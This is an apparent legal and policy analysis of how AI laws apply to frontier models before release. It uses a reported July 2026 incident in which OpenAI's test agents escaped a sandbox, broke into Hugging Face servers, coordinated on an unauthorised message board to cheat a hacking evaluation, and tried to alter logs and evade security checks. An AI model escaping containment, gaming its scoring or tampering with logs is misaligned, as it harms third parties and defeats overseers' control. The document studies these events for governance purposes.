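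The effect on the price of data is harder to measure. Getty announced a licensing deal with OpenAI in June 2026, but *Why is the world’s largest image library partnering with OpenAI?* (Gould, 2026) describes it as a display agreement, so the deal is poor evidence of a market in training rights. A general duty to pay could be very expensive. If the example lab paid the Anthropic settlement's $3,100 for every 100,000 tokens (about one book), its data would cost more than $1.5 trillion. Nobody would charge that much for ordinary web pages, but the sum shows how heavily large training runs depend on exceptions and fair use. The *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* warns that a rash decision in the Like Company case could push Europe towards a licensing economy dominated by foreign multinationals, without resolving whether authors consent.

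Copyright gives developers a reason to choose carefully where they train models, as Getty's abandoned claim shows. There is less reason to think copyright has moved much frontier training, since most of the largest developers were already American. Moving servers helps less with the GDPR, which applies to companies with European offices and, in many cases, to those with European users.

None of these disputes completely stopped a frontier training run. Meta's pause lasted 347 days, almost three times as long as the example lab's entire pre-training, but during the pause Meta released Llama 3.1 and Llama 4, which were trained without the disputed posts. xAI released Grok-3, a very large model, five months after X made its promise permanent.

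Enforcement also tends to come long after the duties begin to apply. Authors and publishers usually sue after seeing a product, and they may need a court to order disclosure to learn what it was trained on. The publisher Like Company could not show that Google had trained on its articles. A lab that kept its model in-house would publish no data summary and have no customers who might recognize copied lyrics in its output, so the songwriter would probably never find out.

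## The July 2026 Hugging Face break-in as a test of these laws

Outsiders learned of an unreleased model in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a test of the agents' hacking ability. A model that OpenAI used only for its own research carried out most of the attack. The break-in therefore happened between training and release, when AI laws require the least.

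### What happened

OpenAI tests its models' hacking ability with some safeguards switched off, so that the results show the models' full ability. It runs these tests in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be isolated from the internet. According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, agents got out of the sandbox, found login credentials exposed on the public internet, and used them to get into Hugging Face, where they looked for material that would help them solve the test. They ran code on 41 of the platform's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found that they had also accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

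The attack involved two models. According to OpenAI, an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role. It was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. Only a small number of staff used it, and OpenAI did not plan to release it. GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part and ran with fewer safeguards than the version customers use.

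OpenAI also let outsiders investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), from the evaluation group METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at the company and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, writes that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unauthorised message board. Within four hours, the agents had found a general way to cheat on the test. They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept their cheating, and also tried to tamper with logs.

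OpenAI had several warnings before the attack:

| Date (2026) | What happened | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents reach the internet from research runs | An internal team notices |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert about agents in a hacking test | On-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | A second alert reveals that agents have taken over an internal service | Staff take the service offline; hacking tests resume on 7 July |
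| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again | |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | |
| 19–20 July | A further alert leads OpenAI to link its agents to the break-in | It stops the tests and informs Hugging Face |
| 25 July | | It stops all training and use of the research model |

The problem began in training runs. In May, agents that lacked a file they needed started leaving notes for one another in a shared internal service. OpenAI was training some of the agents later involved in the July break-in while this was happening. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* adds that training sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. A law that only required tests shortly before release would not have covered any of this, because the research model was never going to be released. OpenAI decided for itself to stop training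 the model.

### Did the EU AI Act cover the research model?

In the legal publication Lawfare, Andrš starts from OpenAI's statement about the research model's role and argues that the Act may cover models a company never releases. She thinks whether it does is especially important for AI systems that create new versions of themselves, since this work often happens inside the company.

The best legal argument for her conclusion is probably Pistillo's reading of recital 97. OpenAI's staff used the research model as an agent with tools, so if any of them worked in the EU, the model arguably counted as being on the market. The exclusion for testing before a model is on the market would then no longer help OpenAI, even though the break-in happened during a test.

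The exemption for scientific research would not help OpenAI much either, because OpenAI trained the model to advance persistence and collaboration between agents. That is product-oriented work by Pistillo's criteria, even if the company never sells this model.

In the most direct reply, The Next Web points out that the Act's duties for systemic-risk models apply once a model is on the market, and this one never was. OpenAI can also rely on the exclusion for research and prototyping in Article 3(63), since its own phrase "research model prototype" matches the exclusion almost word for word. It would be strange if a prototype lost this protection because its maker had decided never to sell it, though one could object that the exclusion applies only "before" a model reaches the market, which implies a later sale.

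On the facts OpenAI has published, the reply is stronger for the research model. Andrš's conclusion would require European users or some other link to the EU, and a generous reading of a recital. The agents' escape also does not clearly make the evaluation real-world testing, because OpenAI did not intend to test anything on Hugging Face.

GPT-5.6 Sol is a much easier case, because OpenAI developed it for customers. Under the Commission's broad view of a model's lifecycle, removing safeguards for a test would not turn Sol into a separate research model. One agent running on Sol executed code on a Hugging Face server, and another copied private data. If OpenAI offers Sol in the EU, the Commission can ask about these actions without deciding whether the Act covers purely internal models. The Act's duties would then clearly apply only to Sol, which did less of the damage than the other model.

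It is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the break-in, even for Sol. Article 3(49) of the Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as death, serious harm to property, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. Access to private data might count as such a breach if it exposed Europeans' personal information. Fining OpenAI would also be difficult, because the break-in ended 20 days before the Commission gained the power to impose fines.

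### Was it a critical safety incident under SB 53?

Pho reported the state's view that the break-in fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. That view is clearly right for the three types of incident that require actual harm. OpenAI lost control of its agents, but the break-in injured nobody and fell far short of what the law counts as a catastrophe.

The fourth type, deception of the developer, does not require an injury. The agents tried to alter logs, and they evaded automated security checks at both companies, according to The Next Web's account of the METR findings. The test measured hacking ability, so OpenAI could not easily argue that it had designed the test to elicit deception. But the deception must also demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk, and the agents acted mainly to get a better score. An official could reasonably think that stealing test answers does not demonstrate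 such a risk. Another could reply that hundreds of agents had worked together for days without OpenAI stopping them.

SB 53 also requires these reports only for frontier models. Outsiders cannot tell from the phrase "comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol" whether OpenAI trained the research model with more than 10^26 operations.

OpenAI made the break-in public on 21 July, one day after linking it to its agents and two weeks before an SB 53 report would have been due. News coverage does not show whether OpenAI also sent California a voluntary report. A duty to report earlier warning signs would have been more useful. If OpenAI had been required to report the 5 July compromise within 72 hours, the deadline in New York and Illinois, officials would have known about it by 8 July, the day agents reached the internet again. Officials would then have had about three days to react before the Hugging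 Face break-in.

SB 1047 might have covered the incident because it did not require an injury and it counted autonomous behaviour that no user had requested, if that behaviour demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. People would still have argued about how much the risk had increased.

OpenAI itself asked California in August to strengthen SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Its proposal, described in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (The Next Web, 2026), would require developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. This would cover the attack on Hugging Face but not an attack that stayed inside OpenAI, such as the one on 19 July,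 when agents gained administrator access to part of the company's own cloud systems. OpenAI proposed stronger security throughout development for such cases.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two general laws but not SB 53.

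The first is the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public by promising secure test environments and constant oversight while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. The second is the law of public nuisance, which covers interference with rights a community shares. Bonta argues that unsafe experiments endanger anyone with a computer connected to the internet, and that the public should not have to pay to protect itself.

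Neither claim depends on whether OpenAI had released the research model. The complaint criticises OpenAI for removing safeguards "while experimenting with and training its models". It also calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", and the warnings in May, June and early July support that claim. OpenAI can answer that it fixed several weaknesses on 5 and 6 July and that the agents then used one nobody had known about. However, OpenAI concedes in its report that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

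The two sides also disagree about how open OpenAI has been. Xinhua reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing but publicly disclosed only 27. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Bonta also alleges the company obstructed the investigation by answering subpoenas mostly with blog posts, public information and redacted messages.

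OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single out one company over a problem every major lab has identified. He pointed to the published reports and new safeguards, and said OpenAI had cooperated constructively (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Other labs may have identified the same problem, but that is a weak defence against a claim that OpenAI misdescribed its own precautions.

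Bonta is asking for penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents once against both defendants, the total would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000.

A count based on the number of misled customers could be far higher. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations. A court order requiring OpenAI to change how it tests its models would probably matter more than the penalties, since SB 53 gives officials no express power to order such changes.

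The nuisance claim looks harder to win. OpenAI can argue that the break-in harmed one company and a few of its customers, and that a possible future attack on a hospital or power grid does not yet interfere with a public right. Bonta will probably rely on the other incidents to show a continuing danger.

The case was still at an early stage in late November, when *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (The News International, 2026) covered the account of it in Bonta's newsletter. The allegations remain unproven.

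### Laws that do not wait for release

Bonta compared AI with cars and toys and said, "Don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards" (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). This loosely describes product-safety law, but it describes general liability better. If a manufacturer's prototype car runs someone over, the victim can sue even though the car was not yet on sale.

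Other officials have also relied on general powers. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* mentions reports of a federal consumer-protection investigation into OpenAI and other developers. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announces a joint demand by 15 states and describes OpenAI as having "released" an experimental model. OpenAI says the main model was never meant for release. Whether the model counts as released could decide a case under the EU AI Act, but a claim about careless testing can succeed either way.

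Private groups are trying the same approach. Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI filed their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies four days before Bonta filed. The groups cite other incidents, including access to an Australian government health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. Unlike the Attorney General, private plaintiffs under this law must show that they themselves lost money or property, which may be difficult for advocacy groups.

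Computer-crime law has no release trigger or research exemption either, but it is harder to apply to the break-in. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes people who *intentionally* access a computer without authorisation. OpenAI describes its agents' actions as unintended, and prosecutors cannot charge a language model. The Act also lets victims sue, but not over negligently designed software. The Act would be more useful against a company that knew its agents were breaking into other people's systems and let them continue.

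Suppose the example lab's agents broke into another company in month 5, before the lab began using the model internally. The lab might not have to report the incident to California, but the victim could sue for negligence if the lab had failed to take reasonable care. The risk of a lawsuit gives the lab a reason to secure its tests, however it labels the model. General law such as negligence may also outlast some of the AI laws, since the FRONTIER Act would not override it.

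Liability also has gaps, because somebody outside the company usually has to suffer harm and find out who caused it. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, but the agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems gave no outsider an obvious claim. Courts also decide only after the event what reasonable care required, whereas a rule set in advance could require a lab to stop a test once agents have escaped.

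Compensation also depends on the developer's ability to pay. According to the advocacy groups' complaint, Anthropic warned investors in November 2026 that a catastrophic AI incident might cause more harm than the entire insurance industry could cover.

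## Proposals to regulate AI use inside the developer

Under general liability law, the example lab is liable for careless tests only after its agents have harmed someone. Several proposals from the second half of 2026 would set rules in advance for the months when only the company can use a model. *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Toh, 2026), a brief for the Brennan Center for Justice, an American law and policy institute, argues that safeguards must cover risky internal uses of advanced models as well as public releases. A legislature that agrees still has to define those uses in terms that a court can apply and an outsider can check.

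### A waiting period before internal use

A fixed delay is the simplest such rule. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, a LessWrong post by annawang (2026), proposes that a developer should wait a set number of days after filing a checkpoint's hash with an auditor before using the checkpoint internally for anything except safety testing. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from the model's exact parameters, so it changes if the parameters change. The auditor can therefore confirm later which version the company filed, and when, without keeping a copy of the model.

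The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because more capable models have problems that short tests tend to miss. Some appear only when many agents work together, a task runs for a long time, or a model has memory.

The wait applies to a model family as soon as any of its checkpoints is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. This avoids a weakness that Kwon and Casper find in the state laws. In their example, a company assesses a system in January, then fine-tunes it and adds tools every day in February. By March the system may be far more capable, but the company can call each change immaterial. Under the waiting rule, the small changes add up because the company compares every new version with the same older model. The word "substantially" still needs a definition. The company also makes the first judgement about whether a model is exempt, although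 it would face a penalty for wrongly treating one as exempt.

Continuing to train the same parameters does not count as internal use. A stricter rule could also stop the lab from training the next checkpoint during the wait, but annawang rejects this because companies would save fewer checkpoints for testing. If the example lab tested its model at 10^25 FLOP and at each doubling, it would file five checkpoints during pre-training. A 10-day pause after each would add 50 days to a 120-day run, while a single test would add only 10. She also expects an "algorithmic overhang", in which researchers would keep finding better methods while training was paused, so capabilities could jump when it resumed.

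The exemption for training could let a lab use a model for ordinary programming work. The lab could choose reinforcement learning tasks from its own list of unfinished work and keep the code that the model writes. A statute could prevent this by letting the lab use that output only to train the same model.

The rule would probably not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in either, because it exempts both training and safety tests. A waiting period would need to be combined with security rules for training and tests.

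### How long the example lab would wait

Anthropic has adopted a version of this idea. The company will wait 14 days before a new advanced model helps to build its successors, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants legislation to include such a speed limit. Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) quotes the details of the proposal, under which the wait would be 60 to 90 days at first and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially.

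Suppose the example lab finishes post-training and files the hash on day 165, tests the model for 15 days, and starts internal use on day 180 as planned.

| Length of wait | Internal use can start | Delay to the lab's plan |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | Day 180, as planned | None |
| 14 days | Day 180, as planned | None |
| 60 days | Day 225 | 45 days |
| 90 days | Day 255 | 75 days |

A 10-day wait would not delay this lab, only one that planned to start using the model almost immediately. Even the 90-day wait would end more than three months before the American release.

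The wait would apply to later versions too. If the lab fine-tuned the model every two weeks, a 90-day wait would leave its staff using a version between 90 and 104 days old, with six or seven newer ones still on hold. Because these waits overlap, the total delay wouldn't grow with each version, but it could grow over several generations of models if the lab needed each model's help to build the next.

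Lifland estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait, starting in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and a 14-day wait by about two weeks. Both figures are medians of very wide ranges. Lifland wants a longer wait. Anthropic postponed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, but by the same estimates this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime.

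A fixed wait does not require the model to pass any test, so when the wait ends, the lab could start using a model that had deceived its testers. Amodei would also let the government block internal training or use that poses an unacceptable risk. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, doubts that such judgements would work, because nobody yet knows how to show convincingly that a model capable of serious harm is safe, and there would be strong pressure to approve it. A fixed wait is a good minimum because an official can enforce it just by counting days, but someone still has to decide what happens when the tests go badly.

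### Nine months, or public release first

The AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes AI forecasts and policy proposals, has suggested a much longer delay. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) propose letting companies use a model for AI research only some months after it finishes training, perhaps nine. They want to slow AI progress once AI is speeding up its own development, and to postpone the point at which a model could sabotage research or shape its successor to serve its own goals.

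The example lab's model finished training on day 165, so the lab could not use it to assist with AI research until about the middle of month 15. By then, American customers would have had it for two and a half months. The lab could still use it for other work, such as answering customers' emails, which annawang's rule would prohibit during the wait.

It is also unclear when a model has "finished training" if its developer keeps fine-tuning it. A lab could not repair an old model and keep using it for research if every update restarted the nine months, but if no update did, the lab could finish a model early and then improve it for months. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) offers a better wording, under which a company may use any model no more capable than those it had trained by the earlier date. The paper also distinguishes delays that apply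 only to the company's own staff from delays that also apply to outside users. Under a staff-only delay, a start-up could use the example lab's released model for AI research while the lab itself had to wait.

Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would bar a company from using a model to build its successor until the model had been available to the public for at least 90 days. The example lab releases its model in month 12, so its researchers would have to wait until month 15. Duties that apply at release, such as California's transparency report, would then apply before the lab could use the model for this kind of research. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI R&D*, would allow only publicly released models in internal research, but with no waiting period after release.

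Patel argues that a company that does not trust a model with the public should trust it even less to build the next one. This argument is persuasive if the worry is that the model might escape control, but less so if it is that strangers might use the model to make weapons. *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026) adds that public use may not reveal what a model would do with access to a lab's research tools and training systems. A company in a hurry would also have a reason to release its model too early.

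### Defining internal use in a statute

Any rule about AI-assisted research has to define the term. Amodei points out that Anthropic has for years used models to make calculations on its chips more efficient and to write code that filters data. At the other extreme, a model might one day build its successor without human involvement. Lorica asks whether using a coding agent to improve a training pipeline would count, and whether it matters if the agent also runs the experiments and selects the best results. A definition that included all AI-written code would prohibit ordinary programming, while one limited to full automation would apply too late.

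Banning all internal use except testing avoids this problem, but testing can be hard to distinguish from use. Tests on real work are often the most informative, since a model may recognise an artificial test and behave better during it. A lab could therefore honestly describe a month of real programming as an evaluation. It would be easier to check whether the lab adds the resulting code to its products or research systems, in which case it is using the model.

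Kwon and Casper describe several ways to decide when duties should apply and what they should require, without recommending any one of them.

| Option | What it would mean for the example lab | Trade-off |
|---|---|---|
| Functional trigger | Duties apply when the lab relies on the model's work, lets it into sensitive systems or runs it with fewer safeguards | Well targeted, but officials depend on the lab's own account |
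| Mechanical threshold | Duties apply once running the model has taken a set amount of computation | Easier to verify, but may not match the risk |
| Assessment trigger | The lab reassesses the model when tests show, for example, sophisticated deception, or after a pattern of incidents | Follows real changes, but the lab could train the model to pass |
| Ongoing oversight | The lab logs every change, and officials inspect it periodically | Suits a model that keeps changing, but costs more and needs expert inspectors |
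| Fuller reports | California receives test data and methods as well as summaries | More informative, but the state needs experts and secure storage |

To see how a mechanical threshold might work, suppose a law set it at 10^24 FLOP. At two operations per active parameter for each token, the lab's trillion-parameter model could write

10^24 ÷ (2 × 10^12) = 5 × 10^11 tokens.

If 10,000 agents each wrote 50 tokens a second, they would reach the threshold in under 12 days. A hundred agents would take more than three years, but a hundred agents with control over training runs could be more dangerous than 10,000 that summarise documents. If tests counted towards the total, the lab would also have a reason to test less. A sensible law might impose duties at the threshold or as soon as the model can change code or launch training runs, whichever comes first.

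### Checking compliance without inspectors

A filed hash identifies one version of a model, but it does not show whether staff are using a version the company never filed. New York partly addresses this problem. According to Kwon and Casper, large developers there must file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model, and renew it every two years. State officials then know which companies to ask, but not which models those companies use internally.

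Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that even a rule delaying internal use needs audited records of how a company uses its computing power, because the company could otherwise move the prohibited work to unmonitored chips. This objection is strong because an auditor who receives only hashes can punish a company for using a filed model too early but cannot detect a model the company kept secret.

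Auditors could also work inside the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for evaluators with the same access as employees, because many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model. Apollo is preparing to offer this service, so it stands to benefit from the idea. Anthropic agreed in October to an independent assessment by METR, and Amodei wants similar access to be compulsory at all frontier companies.

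Who pays the auditor also matters. Lorica notes that before the financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their securities, and many bad mortgage securities got top ratings. He would prefer independent standards, modelled on the product-testing organisation Underwriters Laboratories.

Penalties can partly compensate for weak detection. Kwon and Casper suggest blocking a company's releases until it complies internally, or making executives personally liable if they knowingly misrepresent how the company uses its models. They still think employees may be the only reliable source of information about violations, so a waiting period would need broader whistleblower protection than SB 53 offers.

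### Moving the work abroad

A company could try to avoid a waiting period by doing the restricted work in another country. Copying the example lab's model abroad is easy, but moving enough chips for frontier research is much harder. Staff abroad could also send requests to American servers, and a rule that covered only use within the United States might not apply to them. The law should apply to the developer and its affiliates wherever their staff or servers are. This would be harder for a state to enforce than for the federal government.

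Foreign competitors are a separate concern. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the United States has room to slow down because it has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. This makes a wait of a few months somewhat less worrying. But Lifland thinks keeping the risk very low would take many years of slower development, which would probably require an agreement with China.

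### An exemption that leaves the rule intact

A waiting period could slow safety research, because safety researchers also want to use the best model. Under annawang's rule, they could test it but not use it to write tools for studying other models. Her narrow emergency exception lets the auditor release one named checkpoint early to respond to a specific incident, for example when a patched model could stop a model that is already causing damage. Amodei's version restricts only work that makes future models more capable, so most safety research could continue, but someone would have to separate the two kinds of work.

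In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose limiting capabilities research to 15% of a company's computing power and counting safety research separately. They roughly estimate that this would delay rapid AI self-improvement by a year. A company would then have a strong reason to label its work as safety research, much as critics fear with the research exemptions in the EU AI Act.

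Publication may be a better test than purpose. In a related proposal for reserving computing power for safety, Lifland and colleagues would require companies to publish all the resulting code and outputs, with limited exceptions. A company gains little by disguising secret capabilities research as safety work if its competitors can read the results. A waiting-period law could borrow this idea in a clause such as:

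*During the waiting period, a developer may use a model for a safety research project if it registers the project with the auditor beforehand, keeps the model's output out of its products and out of work on any other frontier model, and publishes the code and results. If publication would be dangerous, the developer must give them to the auditor instead. Security and incident-reporting duties continue to apply.*

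This clause exempts a project, while the EU's scientific-use exemption covers a whole model or system. The example lab could use its new model to help study how an older one works and publish the study, but it could not let the new model improve the lab's training code, even if the lab called the improvement a safety measure.

The clause would also delay some useful work. Much safety research aims to change how a lab trains its next model, but if the new model had helped develop a method, the lab could not apply that method until the wait ended. That seems acceptable for 10 days and perhaps for 90. Over nine months, the lab might have to train its next model without a safety method it had already tested, so a law with such a long wait would need to let the auditor approve individual methods early.

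## What the laws have in common and what they mean for frontier research

No law in force makes a developer wait a fixed time before using a new model in its own research, as the proposed waiting periods would. The table shows what the main laws would require at each stage from a large company that already sells AI, trains a model above every threshold and plans to release it in each place. It leaves out incident reports and whistleblower rules. The New York and Illinois acts have passed but do not take effect until January 2027.

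| Law | Start of training | During training | Internal use | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Notify | Assess and reduce risk (disputed) | Assess and reduce risk (disputed) | Document; assess and reduce risk |
| California's SB 53 | Document, in a safety framework | Follow the framework | Follow the framework; document, in quarterly summaries | Document |
| New York's RAISE Act | Notify; document, in a safety framework | Follow the framework | Follow the framework; document, in quarterly summaries | Document |
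| Illinois' act (framework and yearly audit from 2028) | Document, in a safety framework | Follow the framework | Follow the framework | Follow the framework |
| China's rules | Possibly an ethics review | None | None | Document; assess the service; officials can delay the launch |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | None | Probably none | Assess and reduce risk (arguable) | Assess and reduce risk |
| Copyright law | Permission from authors, unless an exception or fair use applies | The same | Courts disagree on whether the model contains copies | Courts disagree on whether the model contains copies |
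| GDPR | A legal ground for using personal data | The same | The same, if the model contains personal data | The same, if the model contains personal data |

Following a framework can require a company to assess and reduce risk, but only as far as it has promised to. The duties in the AI laws mostly become heavier or clearer as release approaches. Copyright and data protection law matter most at the start, when the company collects its data.

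### Does any law require permission to train?

Critics of these laws often say that a company can start a training run of any size without asking permission. This is true in the EU, where the developer sends a notice and does not wait for an answer, and in California, where nobody has to approve the safety framework.

New York's law comes closer to requiring a permit. A large developer that has not filed its disclosure statement cannot lawfully start developing a frontier model in the state. But Kwon and Casper treat the filing as registration, and they describe no power for the regulator to refuse a company that has filed properly.

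The critics may be wrong about China, at least as its rules are written. If the trial rules on ethics review cover training a large language model, a Chinese lab needs permission before it starts. However, the first reviewers usually work for the lab's own institution.

Copyright law also requires permission, but from authors. A songwriter can refuse to license her lyrics but has no control over the rest of the training run.

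### Why lawmakers waited until release

The EU's stated reason for exempting research from its AI Act is freedom of science. According to recital 25, the Act should not undermine research and development, but all such work should still follow recognised ethical and professional standards.

Freedom of science is a good reason to leave small laboratories alone, but not to ignore a training run that costs $300 million. The exclusion gives a company that trains a commercial model in secret the same freedom before release as a university group that publishes everything. A computing threshold, like a rule based on timing, spares officials from having to tell science from product development, which a defender of the exclusion could say they do badly. The largest K2 model, built at a university, took about a fiftieth of the computation needed to reach SB 53's threshold, so it falls below the threshold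 even though SB 53 has no research exemption.

The EU also has a constitutional reason. It can legislate only where its treaties give it power, and the AI Act rests mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows laws that improve the internal market. In 2000 the EU's Court of Justice annulled a directive banning most tobacco advertising because the internal market power does not give the EU a general power to regulate. A developer could use the same argument against a rule on training a model that nobody will ever sell.

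The EU's internal-market power made a market trigger the safe choice for its AI law, but not the only one. REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, rests on the same power, yet it bars companies from manufacturing a tonne or more of most substances a year without registering them, even if none has been sold. It exempts product-oriented research from registration for five years, but only if the company notifies the chemicals agency. The EU could have written a similar clause for AI. Its legal basis also does not explain why American states, too, require public reports at release.

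Another reason comes from product law, which assumes that a product inside the factory cannot hurt outsiders. The Hugging Face break-in is a counterexample. A stolen model can also be dangerous well before its release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that in tests before release, Astra, later sold as GPT-6 Astra, found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. Astra was the first model OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity.

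Internal versions may also behave worse than the ones customers get. OpenAI built a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, with targets the model was not supposed to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to reach them in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did.

Kwon and Casper add that internal use is "upstream" of release, because a company's most capable internal systems shape its later products. An employee could also misuse such a system, by accident or on purpose, since staff can often change its instructions and connect it to other tools. But fraud and bad medical advice mostly require users, and a released model has many more of them. The objection supports adding duties before release, but it would be a mistake to drop the duties that apply afterwards in exchange.

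The best reason for a release trigger is probably that officials hear about a launched product from users, researchers, journalists and competitors, regardless of what the company chooses to tell them. For example, Jackson (2026) mentions in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that the UK's AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation. The institute's tests differed from OpenAI's, so both sets of results can be right, but someone who had read only OpenAI's would have had a more favorable view of the model.

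The objection is that the law itself is partly why officials lack information about internal systems. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which officials cannot demand information about an internal system until they know the law covers it, but cannot know that without the information. A duty to notify, like the EU's, solves this problem with little effort.

A notice requirement only works if the law can specify which training runs must be reported, and this has become harder. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. backslashN calls this bad news for agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters, because dangerous models might soon come from clusters that nobody monitors. Lawmakers can lower the threshold, but each reduction covers more developers, including some with nothing dangerous to report. Rules that apply at release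 avoid this problem, because a public launch is visible however little computation went into the model.

### Do the laws leave frontier research untouched?

A stronger criticism is that these laws barely affect frontier research. On this view, models gain their abilities during training, which needs no approval, and internal use, which needs little, so the important work is over by the time the law applies.

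Developers outside China need no approval to train a model, as the table shows, but they still have duties during training. A company that has signed the EU's Code of Practice must test its model at points it has chosen and protect the parameters. These duties take some computation and staff time, but they stop a training run only if the company itself finds the risk unacceptable.

The requirements for internal use vary by jurisdiction. China has none. California requires a framework and quarterly summaries, which hardly slow research. The EU's requirements are uncertain. If Pistillo is right that internal models can count as being on the market, signatories of the Code would have to evaluate those models for, among other things, the ability to automate AI research. A lab with engineers in Dublin would then face serious duties during internal use, the stage at which critics say no rules apply.

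The claim about where abilities come from is almost true by definition, because training gives a model its abilities. It is more interesting as a claim about progress from one model to the next. Pre-training normally happens before release, and so does the reinforcement learning that, as Kaplan notes, teaches a model to solve science problems and write code.

Much of the recent progress has come from better methods, which developers often find in small experiments before the main training run. The European Commission does not count these experiments as part of a model's life. If anything, the critics understate their case, because some of the most important research happens before the training run they complain about.

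### What unreleased models have done

GPT-4 is the usual example of a long gap between internal use and release. OpenAI had it internally for six months before the public did. That gap is little evidence of research speed. OpenAI said at the launch that it had spent six months making the model safer, which is what most regulators would want a company to do with the time.

Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) presents an algorithm for a famous logic problem, which asks whether some choice of true and false values can satisfy a long list of conditions. The algorithm refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that every method for solving this problem needs time that grows exponentially with the problem's size. Many other results relied on that conjecture. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October without human input.

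Anthropic has since published more about its internal models. 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's charts, highlights three from August, September and November 2026, none of which was public in early December. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's best released model. A chart OpenAI published two weeks earlier also included an unreleased model from November.

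These examples show that the best models are often inside the company, where few legal duties apply, but not that using them internally makes the next model arrive sooner. An algorithm for 3-SAT is a result in computer science and does not by itself improve a training run.

The evidence for that is mostly statements by executives. Kwon and Casper cite Amodei's statement that AI wrote about 90% of Anthropic's internal code, and another that Claude plays a "very active role in designing the next Claude". Both date from January 2026 or earlier. The share of code AI writes is a poor measure of speed, because people may still make the decisions that limit the pace of the work. Staff can also use released models, and the code figure doesn't separate code written by those models from code written by unreleased ones. The legally important measure is how much an unreleased model adds to what released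 ones already do.

Companies may begin to publish better figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that they report how much of their AI research AI does, how well people oversee the AI's actions, and how they divide their computing power. Anthropic has published its own first figures and plans to let outside evaluators monitor them. If the figures prove reliable, a legislature could require every company to report them.

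### How release rules can reach training

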